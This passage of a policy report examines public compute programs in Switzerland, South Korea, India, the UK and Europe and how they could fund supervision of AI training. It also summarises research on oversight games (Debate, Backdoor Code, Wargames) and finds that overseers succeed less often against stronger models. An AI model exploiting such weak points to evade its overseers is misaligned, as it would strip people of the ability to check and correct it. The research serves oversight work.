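| Comparing the five best in pairs | 0.73 million | 3,000 | 32 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Writing all the answers | 9.4 million | 1,000 | 72 billion at most | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

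The token counts are probably too high. The table allows 1,000 tokens for a question and its answer, but the training settings in the report imply that a typical answer was around 170 tokens.

Grading comes to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than a hundredth of 1 percent of pretraining. Writing the answers as well brings the share to about 0.03 percent. Chips usually do less useful work per hour when writing and grading short texts than when pretraining. If they were ten times less efficient here, writing and grading would have taken about 17,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3 percent of the main run. Ten full runs for experiments would raise that to around 3 percent. A single run would fit inside one Rapid Access award from the UK program.

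In the team's tests, comparing answers in pairs worked slightly better than scoring them one at a time, but the team still compared only the top five to save compute. Comparing all 20 answers to every controversial prompt would have meant 190 pairs per prompt instead of ten. On the same assumptions, that would have taken about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04 percent of pretraining compute.

Chips were probably not the main constraint. Coles and colleagues report that pretraining ran from March to early August 2025 and that the team finished post-training, evaluation and release by early September. Some preparation overlapped with pretraining, but the schedule left little time to study the judge's mistakes.

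Software was another obstacle. Reinforcement learning requires running several copies of models at once to write and grade answers, and the tools for this had seen little use on large supercomputers. Coles and colleagues found a bug in which two processes on a machine could pick the same network port. The chance of a collision somewhere in the job was about 0.6 percent at small scale and 78 percent on 256 machines. Building a new software package to test a fix could take eight to ten hours. A team that wanted to use debate or step-by-step grading during a large run would face similar problems, and more GPU-hours would do little to solve them.

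People did a small part of the supervision. The team used the volunteers' 800 labels to test the sorter, and its members checked the finished models by hand for dangerous answers, including about weapons and medical disinformation. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought should delay the release. Otherwise the team relied on open datasets, a ready-made reward model and a judge model from Alibaba, all of which others had already paid for.

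The team gave up some quality by removing training examples whose licenses restricted reuse. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average score on 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417, a drop of 5.8 percent. This resembles a safety tax, although the purpose was legal compliance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the trade as necessary for responsible development.

### The second version of Apertus

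CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe how they continued training the existing models on text, images and audio, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. At the original run's speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, the large model's extra training would take about 770,000 GPU-hours. A British team could request that much in the open access call, but not enough to train the original. Updating an open model is therefore a far more realistic use of most public programs than training one from scratch.

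In post-training, Xu and colleagues added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. They then trained the small model on the charter, but released the large model without that stage. They also published the preference pairs and the scored answers behind them, so outsiders can inspect what the graders rewarded.

Swiss AI's documentation page for Apertus v1.5 8B lists tests for bias, toxic language, hazardous knowledge and resistance to manipulation in several languages. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Not having to compete makes it easier for the team to spend time on values and compliance, which might not raise a benchmark score.

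### South Korea's elimination rounds

In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams for its Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which is meant to produce strong domestic models. The teams were led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the ministry offered chips, data and support for talent, and planned to eliminate one team every six months. In return, the teams had to develop their models in-house, and a good open-source policy helped them win a place.

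The first evaluation ended on January 15, 2026, and the ministry removed two teams, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported. NC AI fell short in the combined benchmark, expert and user evaluations, according to Venture Square. Naver Cloud passed on benchmark scores but failed the independence criteria, according to DigitalToday. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the ministry allowed ten days for objections and opened an extra place that eliminated teams could also apply for.

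Motif Technologies, a smaller company, won the extra place. The other three teams had from January to June to build their next models, and Motif had from February to July (DigitalToday gives the schedule). On August 18 the ministry eliminated Motif and sent Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research through to the next stage. In The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026), the ministry explains that Motif lost "by a narrow margin" on a total made up as follows:

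| Part of the second evaluation | Points |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 |
| Expert evaluation | 35 |
| User evaluation | 25 |

The result was controversial. Han and Kim (2026) report that Motif had ranked first, with a score of 47, on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They also report that it was competitive in the benchmark and expert parts, so the user evaluation probably caused its defeat. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) complain in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, a commentary from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the tournament eliminated the best open model from outside China.

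None of the evaluation's three parts specifically covers safety or how a team supervised its training. *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project* (Yoo, 2026) describes the evaluation as covering global benchmarks, real-world applications and usability for the public. Experts may have considered safety within their 35 points, and users may have marked down a model that gave harmful answers. But both groups judged finished models, and a model that had learned from a weak grader to please its readers could do well in a short trial.

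DigitalToday reports that the ministry and the five original teams worked out the method and criteria for the first evaluation together. A team facing elimination has little reason to propose a test that would force it to spend more on checking.

The next stage comes with a substantial award of chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) mentions 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the three teams, which could mean 1,000 each or 1,000 in all. Over six months, 1,000 chips would supply about 4.4 million GPU-hours. A team with 1,000 chips could come close to the GPU-hours of the main Apertus run, on a newer and faster chip. If the three teams shared them, each would have about 1.5 million GPU-hours.

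Even that stage may change. On the day of the second result, Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were far behind the world's best. Yoo reports the government's more optimistic view that the new models were narrowing the gap. Both can be true, but a program restructured around catching up is unlikely to start asking teams for slower and more careful training.

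### India's subsidized chips

India's government pays part of the price when approved users rent chips from private companies, rather than running its own AI supercomputer for this purpose. The program, the IndiaAI Mission, has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. That is ₹103.72 billion, or about $1.2 billion at 85 rupees to the dollar, and it covers all of the mission's work, not only chips.

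India's common compute capacity passed 34,000 GPUs in May 2025 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). By February 2026 it had passed 38,000, according to a ministry statement in New Kerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026). The minister told parliament that the average subsidized price was ₹65 per GPU-hour, or about 76 cents (siliconindia, *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*).

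A few developers receive much larger awards to build whole models. The first was Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced that Sarvam would develop an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* (Indian Startup News) reported that the company would have 4,096 H100s for six months. Running nonstop, they would supply about 18 million GPU-hours, three times as many as the main Apertus run used.

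Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore (about $12 million) on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore (about $29 million). It also reports that the government pays the whole compute bill for teams building foundation models. The two claims conflict, because ₹98.68 crore is 40 percent of the cost, the ordinary rate for other users.

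The project cost appears to include only the price of the chips. Spread over 18 million GPU-hours, it comes to about ₹138 an hour, or ₹83 after a 40 percent subsidy, which is consistent with the ministry's promise of a price below ₹100. Sarvam may have received the rest of its support in another form, or the published figure may predate the more generous rule. Until the ministry publishes the terms, the public contribution to the run can only be estimated at between $12 million and $29 million.

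According to Outlook Business, the full subsidy covers building the core model, while inference and applications get 40 percent. Grading is inference, so if the ministry applied the rule literally, an hour of training would cost the developer nothing and an hour of grading about ₹83. At that rate, the 300,000 GPU-hours used by judges and critics in the hypothetical training run would cost the developer roughly $290,000. The ministry may well count grading during training as part of building the model, but a developer would want to know before designing the run.

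Other developers have since joined Sarvam. Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models* describes a plan by Soket AI Labs for another 120-billion-parameter open model, and plans by Gnani.ai and Gan.ai for smaller ones. By February 2026 the ministry had shortlisted twelve teams. *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment by the Indian think tank IMPRI, names BharatGen, a project at IIT Bombay, as the largest beneficiary, with ₹900 crore to ₹989 crore, nine or ten times the subsidy reported for Sarvam. It also lists a finished 105-billion-parameter model from Sarvam, somewhat smaller than planned.

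In return, the government expects models built in India and trained on Indian data, and in Sarvam's case an open release. The public announcements mostly cover chips, languages and how developers are selected, and there is no sign of elimination rounds like South Korea's. The ministry presents the mission's governance framework for safe and trusted AI as separate work. The announced awards do not tie a developer's chips to how it grades outputs or how many people check them.

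### What rules and deadlines did to the teams

None of the three governments has publicly made expensive supervision a condition of its compute. The Swiss team wrote a charter because that was one of the project's own aims, and even there the grading was cheap. The Korean case shows that a funder can impose a costly requirement that has little to do with performance. Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but lost its place because its model was not independent enough, and the remaining teams now know that borrowing too much from foreign models can end their funding.

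Independence may conflict with supervision, however. The Apertus team used a foreign company's judge instead of building one. It isn't clear whether a foreign judge would count against a team under South Korea's rule if the model is home-grown. If it did, teams would have to build their own judges or hire people to grade. That would raise the cost of supervision without necessarily improving it, since a team's own judge could be weaker.

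It is harder to tell whether the elimination rounds changed how teams train, because every team faced the same rounds and none of the public results show how teams split compute between training and checking. The incentives are clearer, since teams had six months to build a model and Motif lost by a narrow margin. The Apertus team gave up 5.8 percent of its average benchmark score to keep its data clean, but a Korean team that did the same might have lost its chips. Staged awards make teams work harder on whatever the funder scores, so a tournament that gives no points for supervision probably discourages supervision more than a plain grant does.

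Funders already know how to require open release, and that requirement could do more for supervision than it does now. Most of the prompts the Apertus team used for preference training came from a collection that the Allen Institute for AI published with its OLMo 2 model. If the institute publishes the human labels and graders' scores from its NSF-backed project as well as the models, teams elsewhere can use checking that they could not have afforded to commission.

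## Public compute measured against frontier training budgets

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published compute estimate, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Apertus, which was trained on thousands of publicly funded chips, used a little over 1 percent of that. No current public program could pay for a run like Grok 4's, but one might be able to pay for the supervision, which is only part of a run's cost.

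### Grants and machines against one training run

Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about speed. A GH200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision at which developers have mostly trained large models. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so a realistic figure is about 35 percent of the peak:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds = 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour

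The Apertus run, which used the same type of chip, is a useful check. It used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about 6 million GPU-hours, which is 31 percent of the peak rate. Advertised speeds are much higher. *Isambard-AI* (2024) reports more than 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for the British machine, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ per chip, but that is a theoretical maximum for lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic.

| Compute | GPU-hours | FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4 |
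|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award in the UK's open access call | 1.4 million | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/280 |
| Main Apertus run | 6 million | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/74 |
| Sarvam's award in India | 18 million | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1/22 |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 |
| All of JUPITER for a year | 210 million | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1/2 |

The gap is somewhat smaller in chip time and money. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. The largest UK award is 1/176 of those hours, worth $2.8 million at $2 an hour, or 1/175 of the cost. The gap is smaller by these measures because Epoch AI's two estimates imply that xAI's chips ran at more than half of their 16-bit peak. Both estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI warns that they are very uncertain.

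Public machines come closer to supplying the compute used to train older models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2024, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Isambard-AI could supply that in about seven months if nobody else used it. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, would take the same machine two and a half years, based on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

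Grok 4 is already an old point of comparison. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would use around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth has not been smooth, though, and according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. The only estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are informal guesses.

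One of those guesses comes from Nesov's post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment under another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, shows how to reach such a number. About 200,000 H100s perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so three months at 40 percent utilization gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The comment also seems to be by Nesov, so the guesses aren't independent. If they are right, the largest UK award is about 1/740 of such a run, or 1/370 if the award's chips also use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed.

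### The companies' chips and budgets

A training run lasts a few months, while a company's chips are available all year for experiments, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years.

| Public machine or plan | H100-equivalents | Company or company site | H100-equivalents |
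|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| One large Gigafactory, Phase 1 minimum | 40,000 | Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| UK target for 2030 | 109,000 | Colossus 2 data center, late 2026 | 1,475,000 |
| All seven Gigafactories, Phase 1 minimum | 220,000 | Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| | | OpenAI | 1,743,000 |

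These are median estimates with wide ranges. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips between the lab and the rest of the company.

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks. It has about 270 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. At full capacity, it could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in about 32 hours and the work of the largest UK award in under an hour. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second, with about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

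Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that companies don't necessarily devote a whole site to one model. It also indicates how fast these sites grow. Epoch AI put Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts on November 6 and at 1,246 megawatts by the end of the month. That 300-megawatt increase is about 60 times the power that Isambard-AI draws.

The European program has the most funding of the public programs. At an illustrative €2 per chip-hour, the €2 billion of public funding for the first Gigafactory phase would buy a billion chip-hours. That is enough to run about 23,000 chips continuously for five years (43,800 hours), or roughly one more JUPITER. Those chips would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, which matches Nesov's guess for a single model of 2026, but European users would share it until the early 2030s.

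OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At that rate, it would spend NAIRR's $30 million in five hours, the UK's extra £1 billion in ten days, and all five years of first-phase Gigafactory money in 17 days. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to serving users, so these times would roughly double if only research and training were counted.

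Industry capital spending on AI is nearing $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so the first-phase Gigafactory funding equals less than a day of it. Most of the spending presumably comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The comparison somewhat understates the Gigafactories' total budget, since private investors are supposed to pay most of the cost of each site.

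Anthropic's commitments extend further into the future than any public budget. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026), which draws on leaked financial documents, reports that the company spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and expects to spend $518 billion over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it can't cancel. Even if the EU and its member states fund both Gigafactory phases in full, their €10 billion would be about 2 percent of what Anthropic plans to spend.

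### The public share of the world's AI compute

Governments once owned most of the world's large AI machines. Summit, the American supercomputer that supplied most of NAIRR's early capacity, was among the leading machines of its time. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. If both rates continue, the public share will fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent by 2028.

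The UK's planned twentyfold expansion between 2025 and 2030 works out at 1.8-fold a year, the same as the past growth rate of public clusters, while the amount of new AI capacity that companies and governments install each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that continues, the UK could meet its target and still end up with a smaller share of the world's compute.

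A reported 72 percent of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10 percent is in China. The remaining 18 percent or so is in all other countries, including the European and Asian ones whose programs might pay for oversight.

Frontier labs don't use all private compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A government that wanted more compute for oversight could rent it from cloud companies, as the UK plans to do, without waiting years for a new supercomputer. But it would have to pay the market price and compete with labs whose budgets are growing quickly.

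### Paying only for the supervision

A public program to support oversight wouldn't need to pay for a whole training run. Suppose supervision adds 10 percent to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is only illustrative, since measured overheads range from well under 1 percent for Apertus to 66 percent for the search agent with a judge. The extra 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take Isambard-AI about ten months, or 40 million GPU-hours, which would cost $79 million at $2 an hour. A government could afford that, but a frontier lab would have trouble using the compute.

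Secrecy is one obstacle to running oversight on public machines. In the Google DeepMind debate experiment, the same model wrote the solutions and the attacks on them. To run such a critic on a public machine, a company would have to copy its model's weights there and update them throughout training. Anyone who stole the weights would have the product of the entire run. If an open model were the judge, the company could keep its weights on its own machines and send only text, but the text would include its model's answers, which a rival could use to train a competing model. Isambard-AI's designers expected people to work on it through notebooks and other web tools, which is convenient for shared research, but a company protecting its weights would want as few access points as possible.

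The compute would also have to be available all at once. If the run lasts three months and supervision keeps pace with it, the judges and critics would take up about 18,000 chips, more than three times the number in Isambard-AI. The real number would be higher, because supervision comes mostly after pretraining and would have to fit into the last part of the schedule. The largest UK award, used over six months, averages 320 chips. UKRI set aside 8 million GPU-hours each for its science call and the open access call, which together would cover two fifths of the supervision.

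If judges fall behind, the training chips either sit idle or continue without new verdicts. When supervision costs a tenth as much as training, nine idle days in a three-month run would cost as much as the subsidy saved. A company would therefore want guaranteed capacity, which AIRR's terms don't include.

The timing of public calls doesn't suit commercial training either. Applications to the UK's open access call closed on July 17, 2026, and the government listed August 24 as the earliest start date. A lab that missed the deadline would have had to wait for another call. In the ten months that the supervision would take on Isambard-AI, the record for the largest data center would more than double at its recent pace. If training compute also kept growing fivefold a year, supervising a run one year later at the same 10 percent would take Isambard-AI more than four years.

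These obstacles are much smaller for developers below the frontier. In June 2026 the UK's venture fund announced that it would double the AIRR compute for start-ups it supports (Sovereign AI, *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). More than 200 applicants had requested a total of 67 million GPU-hours, which is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a sixth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If a typical applicant wanted 300,000 GPU-hours and spent 10 percent of them on supervision, a 30,000-hour award would cover the supervision.

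### The scale at which oversight experiments are informative

Research on oversight doesn't need as much compute as a frontier training run, because the main question is how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Researchers can create that gap in ability at almost any model size by choosing a weaker judge. What they learn depends on whether the result holds as both models improve.

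*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) is the most direct study of this question. Its framework treats oversight as a contest between two players and gives each an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A player's score in a particular oversight game depends on its general ability. The score is flat below the ability needed to do the task at all, then rises with ability, and flattens again once the task is too easy for further ability to help.

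The researchers first checked the framework on a modified version of Nim, a simple game in which players take objects from piles. They then applied it to four other games: Mafia, in which players try to find the hidden killers among them; Debate; Backdoor Code, which concerns hidden flaws in programs; and Wargames. They also calculated how many levels gave the best chance of success in nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. The table shows the results when the system being overseen is 400 points ahead in general ability.

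| Oversight game | Probability that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Under the Elo formula, a player 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. By that rough standard, the overseer has a real advantage in Debate and hardly any in Backdoor Code or Wargames. Success becomes even less likely when the overseen system is stronger, so a method that works with a pair of small models may fail with a pair of large ones, even if the gap is the same.

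This supports running experiments on several sizes of model, and the flat stages help researchers choose them. A small model on a suitable task can be more informative than a large one on the wrong task. Making a model slightly larger teaches researchers nothing about oversight if it is still too weak to follow a debate about physics, or if the task is arithmetic so easy that every judge gets it right.

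Some findings from small models are also useful in their own right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites many researchers who found that feedback from small, specialized verifiers improved a strong language model in some respect. Someone still has to check whether the verifier keeps up as the model improves.

A hypothetical scaling study shows what public awards could support. A team trains models of five sizes, each with four times as many parameters as the last, from 0.5 billion to 128 billion. It trains each size with a judge alone and again with a debate, and repeats everything three times to separate real effects from chance. Suppose the smallest run takes 240 GPU-hours, as the DecomposeRL run did with its large judge, and that GPU-hours rise in proportion to the number of parameters.

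| Model size | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for six runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 240 | 1,440 |
| 2 billion | 960 | 5,760 |
| 8 billion | 3,840 | 23,040 |
| 32 billion | 15,360 | 92,160 |
| 128 billion | 61,440 | 368,640 |
| Total | | 491,040 |

The study would use about a third of the largest UK award. Without the 128-billion-parameter model, it would take about 122,000 GPU-hours and fit within the upper limit of the Innovator route. A sixth size, with 512 billion parameters, would need nearly 1.5 million hours by itself, more than any award in the open call. On these assumptions, one public grant is enough to measure how oversight changes over a 256-fold range of model size, but not to extend the measurements to the largest models.

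Universities couldn't do such a study on their own machines. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The study would take 14 years on four GPUs. The largest UK award is tiny next to the compute used to train Grok 4, but it equals 40 years of work on four GPUs.

Researchers can also avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from open models, as they did after Google released its language model BERT in 2018. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of papers on BERT at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. It also reports that academic labs' share of the most compute-intensive models fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in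 the early 2020s. It recommends that public programs concentrate on work industry is likely to neglect, including safety research and scrutiny of large models.

Open models are now strong enough for some hard cases in oversight. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input. Few people could tell by reading the code whether such an attack would work, so a researcher could use similar tasks in a secure setting to study whether debate helps a weaker judge.

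Many large open models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can also take less compute to run than their size suggests. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* says the earlier GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time. Its computation per token is therefore closer to that of the 32-billion-parameter model in the hypothetical study, although a team still needs many chips to hold all the parameters in memory.

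Publicly funded researchers still lack access to the most capable closed models, where a decline in oversight would matter most. With a public grant, they can measure whether an oversight method weakens as models grow and estimate from the trend when it might fail. To test that estimate, they would need the kind of structured access to company models that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

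## Does cheaper compute lead developers to spend more on oversight?

A developer that wins public compute still decides how to divide its own chips between making a model more capable and making it safe. If a grant pays for judges and critics that the developer would have run anyway, the developer can use the freed chips for something else. Even a developer that keeps the same split gets a more capable model, which may be harder to supervise. More compute therefore doesn't necessarily improve safety, and some economic models predict that it reduces safety.

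### A model of developers in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model several developers competing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each buys compute at a price per unit and splits it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Two formulas turn the compute into results:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

The first equation gives performance, p. The exponent β sets how much performance rises with compute, so if β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance. The second equation gives safety, s, the odds of avoiding a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. The exponent α plays the same role for safety as β does for performance, and A and B measure how productive the developer is at each.

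The remaining exponent, θ, sets the size of the safety tax. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer also spends more on safety. When θ is below zero, better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a case where the tax may be small, since few people would buy one that was capable but unsafe.

Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize only if there is no disaster. A disaster harms every developer, including the losers. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but doesn't improve a developer's chance of winning.

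For identical developers, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. If a developer doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent. To keep the odds level while doubling its performance compute, the developer would have to multiply its safety compute by 2.8. With θ at 0.5, doubling both would raise the odds by 19 percent.

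A subsidy that lowers the price of compute for everyone, as India's does for approved users, could therefore raise or lower safety. Nobody has a reliable value for θ. The Elo study of oversight games found that oversight succeeds less often as the overseen system gets stronger, which suggests that θ is above zero but doesn't show whether it exceeds α/β. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does.

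The results also come from numerical calculations rather than proofs. Jensen and colleagues used a program to adjust each developer's spending in response to its rivals' until none could gain by changing it, then checked each claim at many settings of the model. Compute is the only input, so the model leaves out human auditors and wages. It covers the part of oversight that runs on GPUs, but not what happens when a developer has plenty of chips and too few people to check the judges.

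### Subsidizing one developer

A government can also give cheap compute to one developer and not to its rivals. In the model, a large enough subsidy of this kind can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Once the rivals can no longer compete, the favored developer doesn't need to hurry and can use the compute for safety. This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that valued more capable AI for its own sake would keep pursuing performance even without rivals.

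Unless θ is low, a small subsidy for one developer's compute reduces safety, and safety recovers only when the subsidy is large enough to decide the race. This is a serious problem for public programs because so much money would be needed. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, so a government would need tens of billions of dollars a year to give one lab a decisive lead. The €10 billion planned for all seven Gigafactories would be far too little, even if one company got all of it.

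With a moderate subsidy, it matters who receives it. Jensen and colleagues tested a race in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and the subsidized developer paid half price. They first assumed that any developer could cause a disaster:

- When θ was low, it was safer to subsidize the weaker developer. Both were willing to invest in safety, and a subsidy to the leader would have widened the gap and pushed the weaker one to cut corners.
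- When θ was higher, it was safer to subsidize the leader, because a bigger lead relieved the pressure on it. Helping the weaker developer brought the two closer together and made both more reckless.
- When θ was very high, the safest choice was to subsidize nobody.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is safer whenever θ is above −1, which covers nearly every plausible case.

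Most public programs do the opposite and help developers that are behind. Their recipients are probably too far from the frontier to affect the race between the largest labs, but they compete with each other. South Korea's elimination rounds closely resemble the contest in the model, because similar teams compete for a prize that depends on relative performance. If θ is high, giving teams equal amounts of free chips in such a tournament is a poor way to encourage caution.

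An alternative is to subsidize the most careful developer. Jensen and colleagues first measure care by what a developer believes safety costs. In their example, a higher value of A means cheaper safety. One developer correctly believes that A is 10, while its rival believes that A is higher. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful developer is safer when the rival is badly overconfident, but subsidizing the rival can be safer when their beliefs are closer. The result for a badly overconfident rival does not hold if every developer can cause a disaster.

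They then measure care by how bad a developer thinks a disaster would be, and the results are even less intuitive. At many settings, it is safer to subsidize the developer that worries less. Subsidizing the more worried developer makes the other sacrifice safety to keep up, and the more worried one may be unable to make up for it. Subsidizing the less worried developer reduces the pressure on the one more likely to sacrifice safety, and the more worried one gives up less safety to catch up. This reasoning doesn't apply to an organization that cares only about safety and not about winning.

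Funders should be wary of assuming that compute for a responsible lab makes AI safer. This doesn't always hold in the model, because the lab can spend the money on anything it wants. Jensen and colleagues leave to future work a contract in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute.

### What happens when a grant is earmarked

A funder can try to avoid the problem by earmarking compute, which means granting it only for safety. For example, a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 95 for performance and 5 for safety. As before, α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5. A government then grants the lab 5 more units for judges, critics and other safety work.

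If the lab keeps its own 5 units in safety, its safety compute doubles to 10 and its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If it moves its own 5 units to performance, safety compute stays at 5 while performance compute rises to 100, and the odds fall by about 4 percent:

(100 ÷ 95)^(−0.75) = 0.96

In both cases the lab spends every granted GPU-hour on safety and can truthfully report that it did. The exponent −0.75 equals −θβ and measures the effect of performance compute on safety.

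| Lab's own units kept in safety | Total safety compute | Performance compute | Share of the grant that is additional | Change in the odds of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 95 | 100% | × 1.41 |
| 4 | 9 | 96 | 80% | × 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 97.5 | 50% | × 1.20 |
| 1 | 6 | 99 | 20% | × 1.06 |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 0% | × 0.96 |

Additionality is the extent to which a subsidy causes spending that would not have happened otherwise. Fungibility is how easily a recipient can shift its own resources elsewhere once a subsidy covers part of its costs. Compute is highly fungible because the chip that runs a judge model today can train another model tomorrow. A compute grant for oversight therefore has low additionality unless the recipient chooses not to shift its own chips to other work or something stops it from doing so.

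The table is still fairly encouraging. The lab would have to move about 93 percent of its own safety compute to other work before the grant did any harm, and even a half-wasted grant raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by a fifth. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A 50 percent chance of avoiding a disaster becomes 59 percent in the best case and 49 percent in the worst, while a 90 percent chance becomes 92.7 or 89.6 percent.

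The worst-case lab has a fixed stock of chips and wants to use all of them, whereas developers in the model of Jensen and colleagues can buy any amount of compute at the going price. A lab that can do this already has as much safety compute as it considers worth the money, so it would stop buying its own 5 units and keep the savings, leaving safety unchanged. Frontier labs in 2026 look more like the worst-case lab, since they are short of chips and would use any that became available.

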